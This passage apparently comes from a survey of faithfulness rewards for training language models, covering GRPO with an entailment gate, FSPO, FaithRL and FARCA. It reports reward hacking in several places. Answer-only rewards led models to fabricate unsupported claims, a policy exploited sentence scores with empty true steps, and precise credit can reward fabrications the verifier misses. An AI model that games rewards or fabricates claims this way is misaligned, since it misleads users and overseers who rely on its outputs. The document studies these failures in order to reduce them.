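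The model first learned from examples and was then trained with GRPO on one of two rewards. One reward counted only correct answers, while the other also included a faithfulness check and smaller terms for relevant and efficient searching. GPT-5.5 graded the results from 0 to 5 on five qualities, and the composite score is the average of those five grades.

| Measure | Examples only | Answer reward | Answer and faithfulness reward |
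|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
| Avoidance of overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| Composite | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |
| Claims that no cited passage supports | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |

Training on answers alone raised correctness by 0.60 points but lowered factual support by 0.43. The composite score still rose because gains on three qualities outweighed losses on two. A developer who tracked only the composite score would have missed that the share of unsupported claims had nearly doubled.

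In one case, both trained models correctly recommended a combination of two diabetes drugs. The model trained on answers alone looked up one guideline and filled in the rest from memory. It said that one of the drugs had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial, but the trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The model trained with the faithfulness reward looked up the trial and gave the correct figure.

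In a further test, irrelevant passages replaced the retrieved ones. Accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points for the model trained on answers alone and by about 17 for the model trained with the faithfulness reward, which evidently relied much more on the retrieved passages. These drops are approximate because the accuracies with the original passages seem to come from the full benchmarks, and those with irrelevant passages from a sample of 800 questions.

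### How the faithfulness reward works, and who checked it

An entailment classifier estimates the probability that a cited passage supports each claim. If every probability is above 0.7, the faithfulness reward is their average. Otherwise, it is −0.5 and the model gets no credit for a correct answer. HARPO uses a similar gate, but applies it to writing quality instead of correctness.

The faithfulness reward has a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the smaller terms, a correct answer whose claims score 0.9 on average earns 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. A correct answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25, less than the 0.45 for a wrong answer with well-supported claims. When Chen, Zhang and Cai removed the gate but kept the rest of the faithfulness reward, 12.8% of claims lacked support. Without the gate or the rest of that reward, 28.5% did.

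The strict rule depends on a classifier that missed about 16% of unsupported claims in a test on 200 pairs. Doubling the weight of the faithfulness reward also made the model hedge and lowered its accuracy by about one point.

The graders were separate from the reward. GPT-5.5 did the main grading, while the training classifier was DeBERTa, a much smaller model. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the evaluation and found similar proportions of unsupported claims, with 32.5% after training on answers alone and 5.2% with the faithfulness reward. Physicians who didn't know which model had written an answer also rated its use of evidence. Their ratings averaged 2.87 out of 5 after training on answers alone and 4.32 with the faithfulness reward.

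Two physicians also checked 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. They judged 29.9% of the first model's claims and 5.2% of the second's to be unsupported, almost exactly the automatic rates. This close match is puzzling because the sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, which should have raised both figures. The direction of the result seems secure, since a 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but the close match is weak evidence that the exact rates are correct.

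### FSPO and the factuality of reasoning models

A reward can also check the reasoning behind an answer. Li and Ng (2025) argue in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that reinforcement learning on final answers makes models hallucinate more. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models on three tests of factual knowledge. On TruthfulQA, for example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

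This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. Several of the reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. In one test, the model chooses the correct answer from two, so guessing should score about 50%. A small reasoning model scored 11.6%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable choice.

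Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) splits a model's reasoning into sentences and compares each with supplied Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. FSPO adds the average of these scores to a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

FSPO then adjusts the advantage for each sentence. If an answer has an advantage of +0.8, a sentence that contradicts the passages gets −0.8 and the other sentences keep +0.8. If the answer has an advantage of −0.8, its supported sentences get +0.8. A model can therefore learn from a correct step even when its final answer is wrong.

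This adjustment does not affect most additions. The council item gives no reason for the delay, so "costs were rising" would score 0 and keep the positive advantage of a correct answer. The only pressure against it comes from the average, because a neutral sentence scores lower than a supported one.

FSPO raised the share of truthful TruthfulQA answers from 38.2% to 58.4% on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. Li and Ng also report that it outperformed ordinary GRPO on a maths test and on the test with two candidate answers. These tests measure factuality from memory, whereas the training reward measured faithfulness to supplied passages. Later comparisons by other teams, described below, were less favourable to FSPO.

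### Checking each step in small reasoning models

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness using questions that come with a passage. On news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave faithful answers 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were free of unfaithful sentences. That share rose to 39.1% when the researchers counted only the sentences that most influenced the answer.

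The 6% figure makes the reasoning look less faithful than it is, because one unfaithful sentence fails the whole chain. When the model answered correctly, about 21% of its reasoning sentences were unfaithful. If errors at that rate were independent, only about 6% of 12-sentence chains would have none.

To test whether such errors matter, Nie and colleagues took correct answers with unfaithful reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions that targeted the faulty step. The tested model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of these questions. This shows that an error hidden behind a correct answer can affect later answers, but the figure overstates how often that happens because the researchers chose the hardest of five questions in each case.

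Training on answers alone made this model's final answers to the news questions more faithful but its reasoning less faithful. The alternative, FaithRL, uses a small classifier, HHEM-2.1, to check each reasoning sentence. When the classifier finds an unfaithful sentence, the model writes a new continuation from the text before it. Both versions share that earlier text, so the difference in their rewards mainly affects what comes after it.

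FaithRL also scores individual sentences. If the final answer is correct, each faithful sentence gets 1 and each unfaithful sentence gets −1, before smaller penalties. Unlike FSPO, it penalises sentences that add to the source as well as those that contradict it. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1, including true ones.

The policy exploited the sentence scores by writing steps that were true but added nothing. To prevent this, the reward subtracts 0.2 each time the model returns to the same earlier sentence, and it also penalizes repeated phrases. A sentence that adds nothing could still earn the full score if it doesn't resemble earlier ones.

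The next table shows averages over five sets of questions and five training runs. Accuracy measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Training | DeepSeek 1.5B, faithful answers | Accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B, faithful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9% | 90.1% | 69.3% |
| Answer reward only | 77.3% | 38.7% | 81.8% | 69.9% |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2% | 90.2% | 69.5% |
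| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

Training on answers alone made one model's answers more faithful and the other's less so. FaithRL did best on both measures for both models. On the news questions, it reduced the share of unfaithful sentences behind the DeepSeek model's correct answers from 21.0% to 7.5%.

Most of the gain in faithfulness seems to come from rewriting the reasoning after an error. Without that step, training with the sentence scores and penalties left the DeepSeek model's answers at 67.2% faithful, about the same as before. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers, so the results don't simply repeat the classifier's judgments. But people checked only the classifier's accuracy, not the grader's. On 200 responses, the classifier found 83% of the hallucinations, and 86% of its flags were correct.

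### Giving each claim its own credit

GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so a single false claim can make the true claims in that answer less likely. Scoring sentences separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, if only the date is wrong in "The council voted 5–4 to delay the repair until spring", the penalty would also fall on the correct vote count.

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual claims. GPT-4o extracts the claims from each reasoning sentence and marks the words that express them. HHEM-2.1-Open, Vectara's small classifier, then estimates how well the supplied passages support each claim. The method converts this estimate to a score r between −1 and 1.

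Because the classifier makes mistakes, FARCA also estimates how much to trust each verdict. It removes the sentence most similar to the claim from the passage and runs the check again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict probably depended on that sentence, but if it hardly changes, the classifier may have relied on something irrelevant. In a pilot study with three classifiers, verdicts were more often correct when their scores changed more.

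The size of the change, Δ, determines a weight w between 0 and 1, which sets how much the claim's own score affects its advantage:

$$w = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right), \qquad A_{\text{claim}} = (1-w)A + w\,r\,|A|$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and A is the advantage of the whole answer. Suppose A is −1 and the claim that the vote was 5–4 has r = 0.9. Removing the sentence that reports the vote lowers r to −0.7, so Δ is 1.6 and w is nearly 1. That claim gets an advantage of about +0.9, even though the answer as a whole did badly.

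The formula works less well for invented additions. Suppose A is +1 and the claim is that the council cited rising costs, with r = −1. No sentence in the item supports this claim, so removing a sentence may not change the score. If it doesn't, Δ is 0, w is 0.31 and the advantage is 0.69 − 0.31 = +0.38. Training would still make the invented reason more likely, though less strongly than before. A low weight is meant to indicate an unreliable verdict, but a correct verdict can also get one when the source contains nothing to support the claim.

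Xie and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 and tested them on four sets of factual questions. On Qwen2.5, FARCA averaged 25.4, GRPO without factual checks 23.2, and FSPO 20.0. On Llama 3.2, FARCA averaged 20.6 and GRPO 18.0. Assigning credit to whole sentences instead of the words of each claim lowered FARCA's Qwen2.5 score to 24.4, and trusting every verdict equally lowered it by almost the same amount.

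These gains are small, and not all of them seem to come from better factual credit, since FARCA also raised Qwen's score on 500 maths problems from 53.2% to 63.2%, even though both methods used ordinary GRPO on the maths training problems. The factual tests again measured knowledge of the world, so they don't show whether a model would summarise a supplied article more faithfully.

### Costs and remaining errors

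The three levels of feedback require different amounts of checking and leave different errors.

| Level | Examples | Checks needed | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output | Roit and colleagues; the reward in *MedAgent-R1* | One per summary, or one per claim and cited passage | True and false claims share the same credit |
| Sentence or step | Li and Ng; Nie and colleagues | One per sentence | Sentences can mix true and false claims, and empty steps can earn credit |
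| Words of each claim | Xie and colleagues | Claim extraction by an LLM, then two checks per claim | Extraction can fail, and additions may get only a weak penalty |

Training can be faster even with more checks. FaithRL took 29.3 GPU hours for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 35.6 for ordinary GRPO, because the model learned to write about an eighth as much text. Claim-level credit takes more computation. For one question with six answers, each with ten sentences and two claims per sentence, FARCA needs about 60 calls to GPT-4o and 240 checks by the classifier.

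More precise credit could make the verifier's consistent misses more harmful, because a fabricated claim that the verifier missed would receive its own reward instead of sharing one with the rest of the answer. FARCA's second check may catch some of these cases, but only if the verdict doesn't depend on the sentence that the check removes. If the classifier accepts "until spring" because it misreads the sentence about the delay, removing that sentence will change the score, and FARCA will treat the mistaken verdict as reliable.
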